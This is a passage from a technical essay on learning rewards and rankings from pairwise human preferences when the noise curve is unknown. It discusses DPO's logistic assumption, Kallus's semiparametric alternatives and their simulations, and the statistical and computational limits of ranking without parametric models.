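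This kind of failure can happen even when the features are normally distributed. In the length example from the previous section, the features are normal and the majority is always right, but raters recognise the better response more easily when it is longer. With unlimited data, a logistic fit tilts towards length by 0.39 radians (22 degrees). A straight-line fit tilts by exactly the same amount, so agreement between the two fits isn't evidence of a shared noise curve.

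The length example also contradicts a remark by Liu and colleagues that the median restriction gives a single index as long as the noise distribution is strictly increasing at zero. The example meets both conditions, but the chance of a correct pick still depends on length as well as on v. Their theorem needs the common curve as a separate assumption.

### Are learned features close to elliptical?

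When a reward model takes its features from a language model's last layer, shuffling the order of the responses makes the feature differences symmetric, but it doesn't make them elliptical. The example with sources and correct answers is also symmetric after shuffling.

Features are unlikely to follow an exactly elliptical distribution. In such a distribution, one feature difference can be exactly zero in a sizeable share of pairs only if all the others are zero in the same pairs. A feature that responds only to computer code would violate this condition, because it would be zero for most pairs of essays while other features still varied. Mixing different kinds of prompts can also make the distribution non-elliptical. The mixture generally isn't elliptical if coding prompts mostly vary one group of features and advice prompts another, though it can be if some prompts just produce larger differences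 in every feature.

The theorem requires E[x|v] to be linear in v only for the true direction b, which is a weaker condition than x having an elliptical distribution. If v sums small contributions from thousands of features, it may be close to normal, and its relationship with each feature may be close to linear. This is less likely if a few features, such as correctness or a refusal to answer, account for most of the reward.

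*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) shows that a straight-line fit gets nearly the right direction if the nonlinearity in E[x|v] is small compared with R², the share of the variation in the labels that the fit explains. Some cases reach the paper's bound, so any better guarantee requires further assumptions. Noise in individual labels keeps R² low, at only 0.22 in the running example, so even moderate nonlinearity could matter.

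Developers can check for nonlinearity by plotting each important feature against the predicted reward difference, using unrated pairs. If the plots bend, *Adapting for the Missing Link* (Weisberg and Welsh, 1994) gives a method that starts from the logistic fit but doesn't rely on its curve. The method alternates between estimating the curve, by smoothing the labels along the fitted direction, and refitting the weights with that curve. This can correct a wrong common curve, but not noise that varies with the features.

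## Can a language model be aligned without assuming a noise curve?

In theory, developers can align a language model without knowing the noise curve, as long as the same curve applies to every comparison. Kallus proved this in work first posted in December 2025 and since revised. For one of the three training methods in that work, the error shrinks at the rate expected if the curve were known, provided the curve is smooth enough. The experiments are small and use simulated labels, and the method that was steadiest on a real language model still contains a logistic formula.

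### Where the logistic curve enters

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model, starts from a problem with a known solution. Suppose developers want high rewards but subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the response probabilities have moved. Write π₀(a|q) for the original model's probability of giving response a to prompt q. The best policy, meaning the best assignment of probabilities to responses, is

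π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) · exp(r(q, a)/τ) / Z(q),

where r is the reward and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) sets out how DPO uses this formula in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

r(q, a) = τ·h(q, a) + τ·log Z(q), with h(q, a) = log[π(a|q)/π₀(a|q)].

The term with Z(q) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The reward difference is then v = τt, where t is the difference in h between the two responses. DPO puts this v into the logistic curve and adjusts the policy to make the raters' labels as likely as possible.

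For example, suppose two responses each had a probability of 10%, and training moved them to 20% and 5%. Then t = log 4. With τ = 1, the model predicts an 80% chance that a rater picks the first response. With τ = 0.1, it predicts 53%. The logistic curve and τ together determine how far the probabilities should move for a given level of agreement among raters.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the logistic curve is wrong. For example, three responses might have rewards of 6, 3 and 0, and raters might follow a logistic curve but answer 10% of comparisons at random. The best response would then beat the middle one 90.7% of the time, and the middle one would beat the worst equally often. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, would be 2.28 for each pair. Log-odds add up in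 the Bradley-Terry model, so it predicts that the best response beats the worst with log-odds of 4.56, or 99% of the time. The best response would actually win 94.8% of the time, with log-odds of 2.90.

No set of rewards fits all three figures, even though the raters' majority preferences are consistent. Wills and colleagues square this mismatch, average it over triples of responses, and call the result the triangle-curl. They prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. A larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity, but not the error due to the triangle-curl.

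Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that with unlimited data the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. If raters compare all three pairs equally often in the example, the closest model predicts 87.5% for neighbouring responses and 98.0% for the best against the worst. These predictions would change if raters compared some pairs more often than others.

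Developers can also make the logistic curve correct by design. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the winner are then

[p₊(a₁)/p₋(a₁)] ÷ [p₊(a₀)/p₋(a₀)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write a response. The log-odds are a difference of two scores, as Bradley-Terry requires. But the learned reward is then log(p₊/p₋), which measures how typical a response is of the strong model. That may differ from what human raters value.

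### How a limit on drift replaces the missing scale

Kallus replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence from the original model and seeks the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. If the limit constrains the policy, the solution has the same form as before, with an unknown positive number β in place of τ, so the reward difference is v = βt.

Raters pick the first response with probability F(v) = F(βt), where F is unknown. Since β is also unknown, we can absorb it into the curve and write G(t) = F(βt). This is a single-index model whose index t is computed directly from the policy's probabilities. Developers can look for the policy whose t, passed through some increasing curve, best fits the labels. They then rescale h, much like changing a model's temperature, until the divergence reaches the limit.

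The argument uses two assumptions. The first, which Kallus calls realizability, is that the best policy belongs to the class that developers are searching. The second is that all prompts share one noise curve, which is already part of the formula for the labels. Realizability ensures that one of the candidate policies has the correct index, but it doesn't make raters equally noisy on all prompts.

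Suppose half of the prompts are about coding and half ask for advice. Each prompt has two responses, and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. The better response leads by 6 units of reward on coding prompts and by 3 on advice prompts. If the average KL divergence from the original model may be at most 0.1, the best policy picks the better response 77% of the time on coding prompts and 65% on advice prompts. Doubling both leads does not change this policy, because multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change which policy within the limit has the highest average reward. Changing the ratio between the leads does change it, because the ratio determines how the policy divides the permitted divergence between the two kinds of prompt.

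A wrong noise curve distorts this ratio. If raters answer 10% of comparisons at random, DPO learns leads of 2.90 and 2.28, which should differ by a factor of 2. After rescaling to the same limit, the policy picks the better response 74% of the time on coding prompts and 70% on advice prompts. It loses only about 2% of the achievable gain in reward, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce that loss.

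Setting the scale requires only prompts and the two models' probabilities, with no extra labels. Kallus proved that the resulting error is of order 1/√m for m prompts, up to a logarithmic factor. Another theorem shows that a small error in h, after the best rescaling, implies a small error in the policy. It assumes a finite set of possible responses, each with at least some fixed probability under the original model. This assumption is reasonable for a short list of actions but hard to justify for paragraphs of text, where even a typical response has a minute probability.

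### How labels reveal the size of a reward difference

If raters agree more on coding prompts than on advice prompts, and the same noise curve applies to both, then the reward differences are larger on coding prompts, but we can't immediately infer how much larger. With only two possible responses per prompt, developers could increase the large differences relative to the small ones and adjust the curve to compensate, and the result would fit the labels equally well.

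A third response can determine the ratio of reward differences. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. If the same noise curve applies to every comparison, these two reward differences are equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large as either. If raters prefer A to C 80% of the time, then doubling the difference raises agreement from 70% to 80%. A logistic curve would give 84%. On other prompts too, a pair with 80% agreement then has twice the reward difference of a pair with 70%.

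Kallus proves the general result with Cauchy's functional equation. If an increasing function turns the learned differences into the true ones, and both kinds of difference add up across triples, the function must be a straight line through zero. The limit on drift then fixes its scale. The proof requires that raters could be shown any of the three pairs from a triple, and that the triples cover the whole range of differences. Collecting two fixed responses per prompt would not meet these requirements, but repeatedly drawing new pairs from the original model could.

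The triangle-curl is based on the same additivity that identifies the rewards here. DPO fails when log-odds don't add up around a triangle. Kallus's methods instead look for a transformation of the choice probabilities that does add up.

### What a bare majority can't reveal

The median restriction allows the noise to vary between pairs, so agreement of 70% on one pair and 80% on another gives no information about the size of the reward differences.

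In the linear set-up, knowing which response most raters prefer was enough to find the direction of b. If a response with five more sources ties with one that is correct, then correctness is worth five sources, and the same weights apply to every other pair. A flexible reward model has no fixed weights. Cubing every reward doesn't change which response is better in any pair, and neither does any other increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt. If the class of reward models contains all these versions, no number of labels can distinguish between them. Kallus concludes that under the median restriction we can learn little beyond the sign of the reward difference.

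In the coding and advice example, a learner who knows only which response is better could believe the two leads are equal. Its policy would then pick the better response 72% of the time on both kinds of prompt and lose about 5% of the achievable gain. The loss is 18% if the learner has the 2-to-1 ratio backwards, and 56% if it uses nearly all of the permitted drift on advice prompts. All three policies agree with every majority.

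For a flexible model, then, the labels may not identify the best policy at all under the median restriction. That would be a bigger problem than the slow cube-root rate, which describes how quickly the estimate approaches a target that the labels do identify. The labels still identify the order of the responses to each prompt, so the weaker assumption is enough for developers who only want to improve on the original model.

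### Fitting the curve alongside the policy

Kallus adapts three classical estimators to policies. The first, Profiled SPO (PSPO), is Cosslett's joint fit with candidate policies in place of candidate weights. In practice, training alternates between updating the policy with the curve fixed and refitting the curve with the policy fixed.

Kallus proved that the PSPO policy converges to the best one, but not how quickly. The proof requires a limit on the complexity of the policy class and excludes indices that take the same value with positive probability. A rate is harder to prove because refitting the curve makes the likelihood surface rough. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses a related idea for lists of items. It fits a rising curve along with each item's strength and joins the curve's points with straight lines.

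### Why small errors in the curve hardly matter

Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) builds on Klein and Spady's plug-in likelihood. For each candidate policy, it estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values of t. It leaves each comparison's own label out of that comparison's average, because including it would make the fit look too good.

This estimated curve can be fairly inaccurate without doing much harm to the policy. Let δ be the size of its error, for example 0.05 if the estimated probabilities are off by five percentage points. At any candidate policy, the error lowers the average log-likelihood by an amount of order δ², because the log-likelihood peaks at the true probabilities. Only differences in this loss between policies affect which one is chosen. If the error changes only gradually from one policy to the next, a policy at distance θ from the best one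 can gain an advantage of order δ²θ, but its distance also lowers the average log-likelihood by an amount of order θ². These balance when θ is of order δ², so the chosen policy is off by an amount of that order, where δ² is 0.0025 in this example.

DPO doesn't have this protection because it uses the same logistic curve for every candidate, so a different policy can partly offset the curve's errors by changing its index. In general, a curve that is wrong by δ shifts DPO's answer by an amount of order δ, or 0.05 here. A method is orthogonal if small errors in the nuisance (here, the noise curve) have no first-order effect on the target. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends orthogonalization for preference learning more generally, as a principle that has worked well in causal inference.

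OSPO's error therefore has two parts, one from searching for the policy and one of order δ² from estimating the curve. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the curve's estimation error δ is about n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second part is then about n^(−2/3), which shrinks faster than the usual n^(−1/2). At 10,000 comparisons, n^(−2/3) is about 0.002 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

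The other part depends on how many different policies the developers search, which Kallus measures with a number p. If we want a finite list of indices that has one within ε of each index in the class, the logarithm of the list's length may grow like ε^(−p) as ε shrinks, when p is positive. The case p = 0 covers classes with finite complexity v, which is roughly like having v weights. For smooth functions, p is the number of inputs divided by the number of bounded derivatives, so four inputs and two derivatives give p = 2.

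- For p = 0, OSPO's error is of order √(v log n / n), which is the ordinary rate up to a logarithm.
- For p between 0 and 2, it is of order n^(−1/(2+p)), which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.
- At p = 2 it is of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

These slower rates come from the flexibility of the policy class, not from the unknown curve, as long as δ² is smaller still. However, Kallus proved the n^(−1/3) error for the estimated curve only for classes of finite complexity, as in the case p = 0. For richer classes, the theorem assumes that the estimate is good enough.

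Kallus also writes that if the curve were logistic, OSPO would have the same first-order behaviour as DPO with the correct model. The earlier efficiency bounds support this for the rate, but not always for the number of comparisons, because even an efficient estimator needs more comparisons when E[x|v] isn't linear in v. OSPO builds on such an estimator, so it should need more too.

OSPO doesn't force its estimated curve to rise, so a policy that ranks every pair backwards can, with a falling curve, fit the labels as well as the right policy does. Developers fix this at the end by checking whether t is positively correlated with the labels and reversing it if not. The theory uses separate quarters of the data to estimate the curve, the policy, the sign and the final scale, so only 2,500 of 10,000 comparisons would go towards the policy. In practice, Kallus recommends reusing all the data.

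### Ranking pairs of pairs

Ranking SPO (RSPO) adapts maximum rank correlation and needs no estimate of the noise curve. For comparison i, let s_i be the index of the response the rater picked minus that of the other response. RSPO takes two comparisons and checks whether s_i + s_j is positive, whereas a method that only counted correct predictions would check whether each s_i is positive. If one rater agrees with the policy where s_i = 2 and another disagrees where s_j = −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the policy still scores. The policy would not score if the disagreement were on the comparison with the larger gap. RSPO therefore rewards a policy for being most confident where raters are most reliable, which is how it learns about the sizes of the differences.

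This version requires a symmetric noise curve. Kallus proves guarantees for a closely related method that matches comparisons labelled 1 with comparisons labelled 0 and doesn't need symmetry. For simple classes, it also reaches the ordinary rate, up to a logarithm. For richer classes, the guarantee weakens quickly because a tiny change in the index can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied comparisons, which makes the set of possible rankings more complex than the set of indices. At p = 2, the bound is of order n^(−1/12), compared with n^(−1/4) for OSPO. Halving the error at the n^(−1/12) rate would take 4,096 times as many comparisons.

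The rates for the two methods are both upper bounds, and Kallus notes that they aren't comparable in general. RSPO might do much better than its guarantee.

A count of positive sums has no useful gradient, so developers need a smooth substitute. Kallus recommends a logistic one, which gives the loss

log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))),

averaged over all pairs of comparisons. Kallus calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO.

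This brings back the logistic curve. If predictions could take any form, the loss would be lowest when t equals the log-odds of the label in every comparison, and Wills and colleagues show that DPO's loss is lowest at the same point. When the true curve isn't logistic, no policy can generally match all those log-odds, because the log-odds of A over B and of B over C don't generally sum to those of A over C. The two methods then reach different approximations, and that of pairs-of-pairs DPO may be better because it uses a wider range of contrasts. But the theorem for ranking doesn't show that pairs-of-pairs DPO converges to the best policy.

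### What the simulations found

Kallus first tested the methods on an artificial problem with prompts drawn from a 20-dimensional normal distribution and 10 possible responses. A randomly chosen neural network determined the rewards, and the policies had the same architecture, so the class of policies included the best one. Each method learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each noise curve.

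The noise curve was an even mixture of two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s, with s ranging from 0 to 1.5. At s = 0, a response that is better by 0.5 wins 88% of the time. At s = 1.5, a response better by 0.5 wins only 51% of the time, one better by 1.5 wins 75%, and one better by 2 wins 94%. Raters at s = 1.5 therefore barely detect small differences, but become reliable rather suddenly as the difference grows.

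| Method | Reward at a KL limit of 0.2 as the shift grows |
|---|---|
| DPO | Good at s = 0, then deteriorates |
| PSPO | Lower than OSPO, but roughly flat |
| OSPO | Highest at every shift |
| RSPO, as pairs-of-pairs DPO | Holds up at small shifts, then deteriorates |

PSPO declined slightly at large shifts. Kallus attributes this to the labels, which carry less information when the curve is almost flat around a tie, and attributes RSPO's decline to its logistic loss. The results fit the theory well, since both methods that estimate the curve kept working when it was far from logistic, while both methods with a logistic loss got worse.

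OSPO's lead at s = 0 is more surprising, because DPO has the correct curve there and should be at least as efficient in large samples. One possible reason is that DPO is harder to train. The simulated labels are so sensitive to rewards that DPO has to make its values of h about 40 times as large as those of the network that generates the rewards, whereas OSPO can fit the labels at any scale. If so, easier training may also explain some of OSPO's advantage at larger shifts.

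The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model lightly trained on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote two responses of at most 128 tokens. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B scored them, and Kallus treated its scores as the true rewards. The labels again came from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves. Each method then trained a small set of added weights without access to the scores.

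The results at a KL limit of 0.5 resembled those of the artificial problem but were noisier, with only four replications. All methods did about equally well when the curve was logistic, but DPO fell behind the three alternatives as the shift grew. Kallus found OSPO and PSPO noisier and possibly unstable, and considers RSPO a good balance of simplicity and robustness.

This test was also milder because the logistic curves in the mixture were less steep relative to the shift, which kept the mixture closer to an ordinary logistic curve. At s = 1.5, a response better by one standard deviation of the reward differences wins 65% of the time, and one better by two wins 80%. A plain logistic curve stretched by a factor of 1.5 gives 66% and 79%. Stretching alone shouldn't hurt DPO here, because every policy is rescaled to the same limit. With four replications and 64 evaluation prompts, it is hard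 to know how much of DPO's decline came from the curve's shape.

Kallus reports both experiments at a fixed number of comparisons, so the results indicate how well each method performs when the logistic curve is wrong. They don't measure how many extra comparisons DPO's rivals need when the curve is right, or how many they save when it is wrong.

### How the code differs from the theorems

The Qwen code differs from the methods in the theorems in several ways, mostly to keep training stable. By default, a run takes 100 steps of four comparisons each, so it updates the policy on at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. This gives the curve-fitting methods little time to converge.

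PSPO refits its curve every 50 gradient steps, which is at most a couple of times in a run. A fitted rising curve also has flat stretches where the policy would receive no gradient, so the code smooths between neighbouring points and mixes in 5% of a logistic curve.

OSPO adds the same 5%. It estimates its curve from a memory that can hold 4,096 earlier comparisons, but the code doesn't update the stored values of t as the policy changes. The argument for orthogonality assumes an estimate that follows the current policy closely. An estimate that lags behind could have a larger effect, although slow training would limit how far the policy moves in the meantime. The bandwidth is fixed at half a standard deviation of t, whereas the theorem requires one that shrinks as the data grow.

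RSPO forms its pairs within each batch of four comparisons, so each comparison is paired with only three others. The theorem assumes that each is paired with every other comparison in the dataset. Larger batches would be an easy improvement if memory allows, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

The final rescaling is also approximate. The theory rescales the probabilities of whole responses, but the code mixes the original and trained models' scores one token at a time. This generally gives different probabilities, because it normalises after every token instead of once over complete responses.

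### When the best policy is outside the class

The 0.6-billion-parameter model with its small set of added weights probably can't represent the best policy exactly. Kallus explains that the common curve still exists in that case, because it is a property of the raters, but none of the candidate policies has the correct index. At best, each method then converges to the closest approximation by its own criterion. PSPO and OSPO optimize likelihood and RSPO optimizes ranking, so they may end up with different policies even with unlimited data.

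A policy that predicts labels well also may not earn a high reward. It could fit common, easy comparisons very well but get the relative sizes of the rewards wrong where they matter most. Kallus doesn't bound this error and says doing so would take new assumptions and proofs. If the policy class is too small, DPO has the same problem even when its assumed noise curve is right.

A method can also fail because the noise curve differs between prompts. Suppose the better response leads by the same amount on coding and advice prompts, but raters are twice as noisy on advice prompts. The best policy picks the better response 72% of the time on both. A method that assumes a common curve estimates the lead on advice prompts to be half as large, as in the earlier example of correctness and tone. Its policy picks the better response 77% of the time on coding prompts and 65% on advice prompts, and loses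 about 5% of the achievable gain. All of Kallus's methods share this bias with DPO, and it couldn't show up in the simulations because all the labels came from one curve.

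## Does ranking a fixed list of items need a noise model?

Developers can rank a fixed list of items, such as the chatbots on a leaderboard, without a noise model by counting each item's wins against random opponents. This is an easier task than a reward model's, which is to score responses that no rater has seen. Knowing the noise curve in advance would reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, unless raters are nearly certain about some pairs. Estimating how often each item beats each other item is harder. Assuming strong stochastic transitivity gives nearly the same accuracy as knowing the curve, but only while raters compare each pair about once, and no known fast algorithm achieves all of that accuracy.

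### Ranking by average wins

Ranking theorists write n for the number of items on the list, so in what follows N is the number of comparisons. The win matrix M holds the probability M_ij that item i beats item j, for every pair. The score of item i is its average over all opponents,

τ_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} M_ij,

which is the chance that i beats an opponent drawn at random. Under a common noise curve, or under strong stochastic transitivity, a better item does at least as well against every opponent, so the scores put the items in the right order. The scores still exist if both assumptions fail. If raters differ, M_ij is the average over the raters who might be asked.

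Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, designed an algorithm that chooses comparisons based on the results so far. To find the top 5 of 20 chatbots, it compares each chatbot with a random opponent in every round and tracks its share of wins, with a margin of error that narrows over time. Once a chatbot's share is clearly inside or outside the top 5, the algorithm places it and stops tracking its share.

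The cost depends on how close the scores are. With only two items, suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, guarantees that about 150 comparisons give the right majority with 95% probability. If raters prefer A only 55% of the time, the guarantee takes about 600, because halving the margin quadruples the cost. For the top k of a longer list, with items numbered from best to worst, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

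Σ_{i≤k} 1/(τ_i − τ_{k+1})² + Σ_{i>k} 1/(τ_k − τ_i)²,

up to a logarithmic factor. Each item contributes the inverse square of its distance from the boundary. Heckel and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that has to work without assumptions can't do much better, even on an easy matrix where every probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8.

Developers often fix the pairs before any labels arrive. Shah and Wainwright had already shown that, in this case, ranking items by total wins finds the top k with about n log n / (τ_k − τ_{k+1})² comparisons, and that no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. Every item gets as many comparisons as the hardest item to place needs. Suppose the 20 chatbots have equally spaced scores, 0.03 apart. Leaving out logarithms and constants, finding the top 5 takes about 22,000 comparisons if developers fix the pairs in advance and 3,400 if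 they choose pairs as labels arrive.

### What a known curve adds

Heckel and colleagues then asked how much an algorithm could save if someone told it the noise curve F and guaranteed that the items follow it. They proved that, on average, it still needs at least

c · log(1/(2δ)) · (the sum above)

comparisons, where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong answer. If every win probability is at least p, and the slope of F lies between f_min and f_max over the range that matters, the constant is

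c = p · (f_min/f_max)² / 2.004.

For the Bradley-Terry model this is 0.164 when p = 3/8 and 0.07 when p = 1/4. For the normal curve it is 0.169 and 0.079. The inverse squared gaps are the same as for the algorithm that does not use the curve, so knowing the curve saves at most a logarithmic factor.

Under a common curve, raising an item's quality by a small amount w raises its chance of beating any opponent by between f_min·w and f_max·w. If the ratio of these slopes is near 1, a comparison with a random opponent gives almost as much information about the item's quality as a comparison with its closest rival, so using the formula to choose opponents gains little.

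Heckel and colleagues showed that matrices that follow a curve are no easier to rank than other matrices. For any win matrix with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, some matrix that follows the given curve has exactly the same scores, and therefore the same sum of inverse squared gaps.

A Bradley-Terry fit and a win count give the same ranking in the common case where raters compare every pair equally often. The fit chooses qualities that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so an item with more wins gets a higher quality. Song and colleagues point out that no such natural ranking exists when some pairs meet more often than others. A win count overrates a chatbot that mostly met weak opponents, and a Bradley-Terry fit relies on the curve to correct for this. Developers who don't trust the curve can draw opponents at random or, if every pair has met at least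 a few times, average the win rates over pairs.

A logarithmic factor can still matter when planning how many samples to collect. With 20 items and δ = 0.05, the upper bound contains log(400), about 6.0, while the lower bound contains log(10), about 2.3. The upper bound also has an unspecified constant. In their simulations, Heckel and colleagues used margins of error less than a quarter as wide as those in the theorem, because the theoretical ones are very conservative.

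### When knowing more does pay

If raters are nearly certain about some pairs, the lower bound is too weak to rule out large savings. For the Bradley-Terry model with p = 0.05, the formula gives a c of only about 0.0009.

In the extreme case, the better item always wins. A sorting algorithm can then find the best of n items with about n log n comparisons, while the win-counting algorithm needs about n² log n. For 100 items, that is roughly 460 comparisons against 46,000, ignoring constant factors. Neighbouring items differ in score by only 1/(n − 1), because they get the same result against every other item. A comparison with a random opponent rarely reveals which of the two is better, but one direct comparison does. The developer can get this saving without the logistic formula, knowing only that the items have an order and that raters never get it wrong.

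This can happen even when results aren't nearly certain. For example, if the better of any two chatbots won 78.5% of the time, however close they were in quality, neighbours' scores would be 0.03 apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, 19 direct comparisons would then be enough to tell two neighbours apart with 95% confidence, while using their scores would take about 3,300 comparisons with random opponents per chatbot. The lower bound doesn't apply here because it assumes a curve with limited slope, which can't jump from 50% to 78.5% at a tie. As with maximum score, the gain depends on raters being unusually decisive about near-ties.

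Heckel and colleagues compared their algorithm, which counts wins, with two others on lists of 10 items that followed the Bradley-Terry model. One of those two algorithms sorts the items using that model, and the other relies on a form of transitivity. Counting wins needed fewer comparisons to find the best item unless the largest win probability was close to 1, in which case the other two did better.

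The simulation then tested what happens when the model is wrong. The best item began with a 53% chance of beating the runner-up and a 91% chance of beating the last item. The researchers replaced a growing share of the entries of M with random numbers between 0 and 1. Win counting kept finding the item with the highest score, using about as many comparisons as the theory predicts. The rival algorithms needed many more comparisons and failed far more often, even when only a small share of the entries was random. The test favours win counting to some extent, because once entries are random, the "best" item is only the one with the highest average chance of winning, which is what the win count estimates. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that the rival algorithms were not designed for such data.

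### Estimating the win probabilities

A ranking doesn't show how often the top item beats the second, so developers who need to know that have to estimate the matrix M itself. When raters have compared each pair once, the usual measure of accuracy is the squared error averaged over all n² entries.

If the curve is known, only the n item qualities have to be estimated from about n² labels, so the mean squared error is of order n/n² = 1/n. Shah and colleagues proved that under strong stochastic transitivity, the best possible error lies between c/n and C·log²(n)/n for some constants c and C. This is nearly the same rate, even though strong stochastic transitivity allows far more matrices than a known curve does. The log²(n) factor could still be noticeable, since it is about 21 for 100 items.

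Transitivity helps this much because it lets developers pool comparisons. If they knew the items' order, they could arrange M so that its entries rise along every row and fall down every column, then average neighbouring entries to bring the error to about 1/n. Not knowing the order adds little error, because the logarithm of the number of possible orders is about n log n, which is small compared with n² labels.

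The lower limit comes from neighbouring items. The probability that an item beats the next one down can be anything from 1/2 to 1, and raters provide only one label for each of these n − 1 probabilities. Each estimate therefore has a sizeable error, and together these errors contribute about 1/n to the average error over the whole matrix.

Assuming the wrong curve can be much worse. Shah and colleagues extended their example of buyers who choose cars by comfort and fuel economy to matrices of any size. No single curve, whatever its shape, approximates these matrices well. In their simulation, the error of a fit with the normal curve stopped falling as the list grew, while a method that assumed no curve kept improving. The normal curve did fit data from a Bradley-Terry model well, probably because the two curves are almost the same for moderate differences in quality.

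Shah and colleagues proved that moderate stochastic transitivity, like the weak form, hardly helps with estimating M. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then the probability that A beats C is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. Suppose all items within the top half of a list are tied, as are all items within the bottom half. Each top item can then beat each bottom item with any probability from one half to 1. With one label for each of these n²/4 probabilities, the average error doesn't shrink as the list grows.

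Assuming only strong transitivity also stops being nearly as accurate as assuming a known curve when raters compare each pair many times. With N comparisons, a correct Bradley-Terry fit has a mean squared error of order n/N. If the ordered matrix is divided into an m × m grid of blocks, strong transitivity allows the probabilities in each block to shift up or down by about 1/m. Each block gets about N/m² comparisons, which is too few to detect that shift if N/m⁴ is below about 1. Setting m = N^(1/4) therefore leaves a mean squared error of order 1/√N, which is larger than n/N once N exceeds n².

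Matching a Bradley-Terry fit to N comparisons then takes about N²/n² comparisons, or N/n² times as many. This multiple is roughly the number of comparisons per pair, so, ignoring constants, developers with 100 chatbots and 10 comparisons per pair would need about 10 times as many if they distrusted the curve. The multiple stops growing at about n, because developers with that much data can estimate each pair separately and need no assumption.

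Whether strong transitivity holds depends on the items. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which human choices did not fit the standard curves but were usually consistent with strong transitivity. In strategy games, transitivity can fail often. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model without transitivity to professional matches of the video game StarCraft II. In the version that predicted best, more than 70% of player triplets violated transitivity.

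Lee and Chen assume instead that a moderate number of hidden skills and strategies explains most of the results. With one comparison per pair of n items, the best possible mean squared error under this assumption is of order 1/√n, and their method achieves it. Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for 100 items, compared with 0.01 under strong transitivity.

### The price in computing time

Shah and colleagues get their upper bound from a method that tries every order of the items and, for each, finds the transitive matrix closest to the data. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Shah and colleagues suspected that no algorithm can compute this estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of n. They showed that a fast method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of results, has a worst-case error of exactly order n^(−1/2). Sorting the items by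 total wins before fitting the matrix gives the same rate.

Total wins can miss a difference between two items that appears only against a small group of opponents, because noise from all the other comparisons hides it. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018) reduced this problem in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* by sorting in two directions. Their algorithm first uses total wins to group opponents of similar strength. It then counts each item's wins within each group, where a local difference is easier to detect. This reduces the error to n^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors. They published the proof a year later in *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations*.

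Liu and Moitra noticed that this approach compares only two items at a time and ignores patterns that many items share. By using those patterns, they reached almost n^(−5/6), given slightly more than one comparison per pair. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, removed that requirement. Once their algorithm has placed some items above a group and others below it, it uses those two sets to compute upper and lower bounds on the group's chances against each opponent. If the bounds are close, all items in the group do about equally well against that opponent, so the algorithm drops that opponent and looks for shared patterns among the rest.

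These rates are simple when written in terms of m, the number of comparisons per item. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. It also assumes at most about one comparison per pair, so its last row applies only to lists of at least 10,000 items.

| Method under strong stochastic transitivity | Mean squared error | Comparisons per item to match the best possible error at m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
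| Search over all orders | m^(−1) | 100 |
| Pilliat and colleagues | m^(−5/6) | 250 |
| Mao and colleagues | m^(−3/4) | 460 |
| Strongest patterns, or total wins | m^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

A Bradley-Terry fit reaches the rate in the first row with ordinary software, if its curve is right. For long lists, then, much of the practical disadvantage of distrusting the curve comes from having no fast algorithm that makes full use of the data.

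Several researchers have conjectured that no such algorithm exists, partly because of a link to the planted clique problem. The task in that problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network of n points. The group is detectable in principle when it is much larger than log n, but known fast algorithms find it only when its size is at least of order √n. As Mao and colleagues explain, Shah and co-authors had shown that if this problem is as hard as presumed, no fast algorithm can adapt to easy matrices better than win counting does. That result led them and others to expect a similar barrier for the average error.

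*Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025), a survey for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes the conjecture as still open for strong transitivity. No later paper seems to have settled it.

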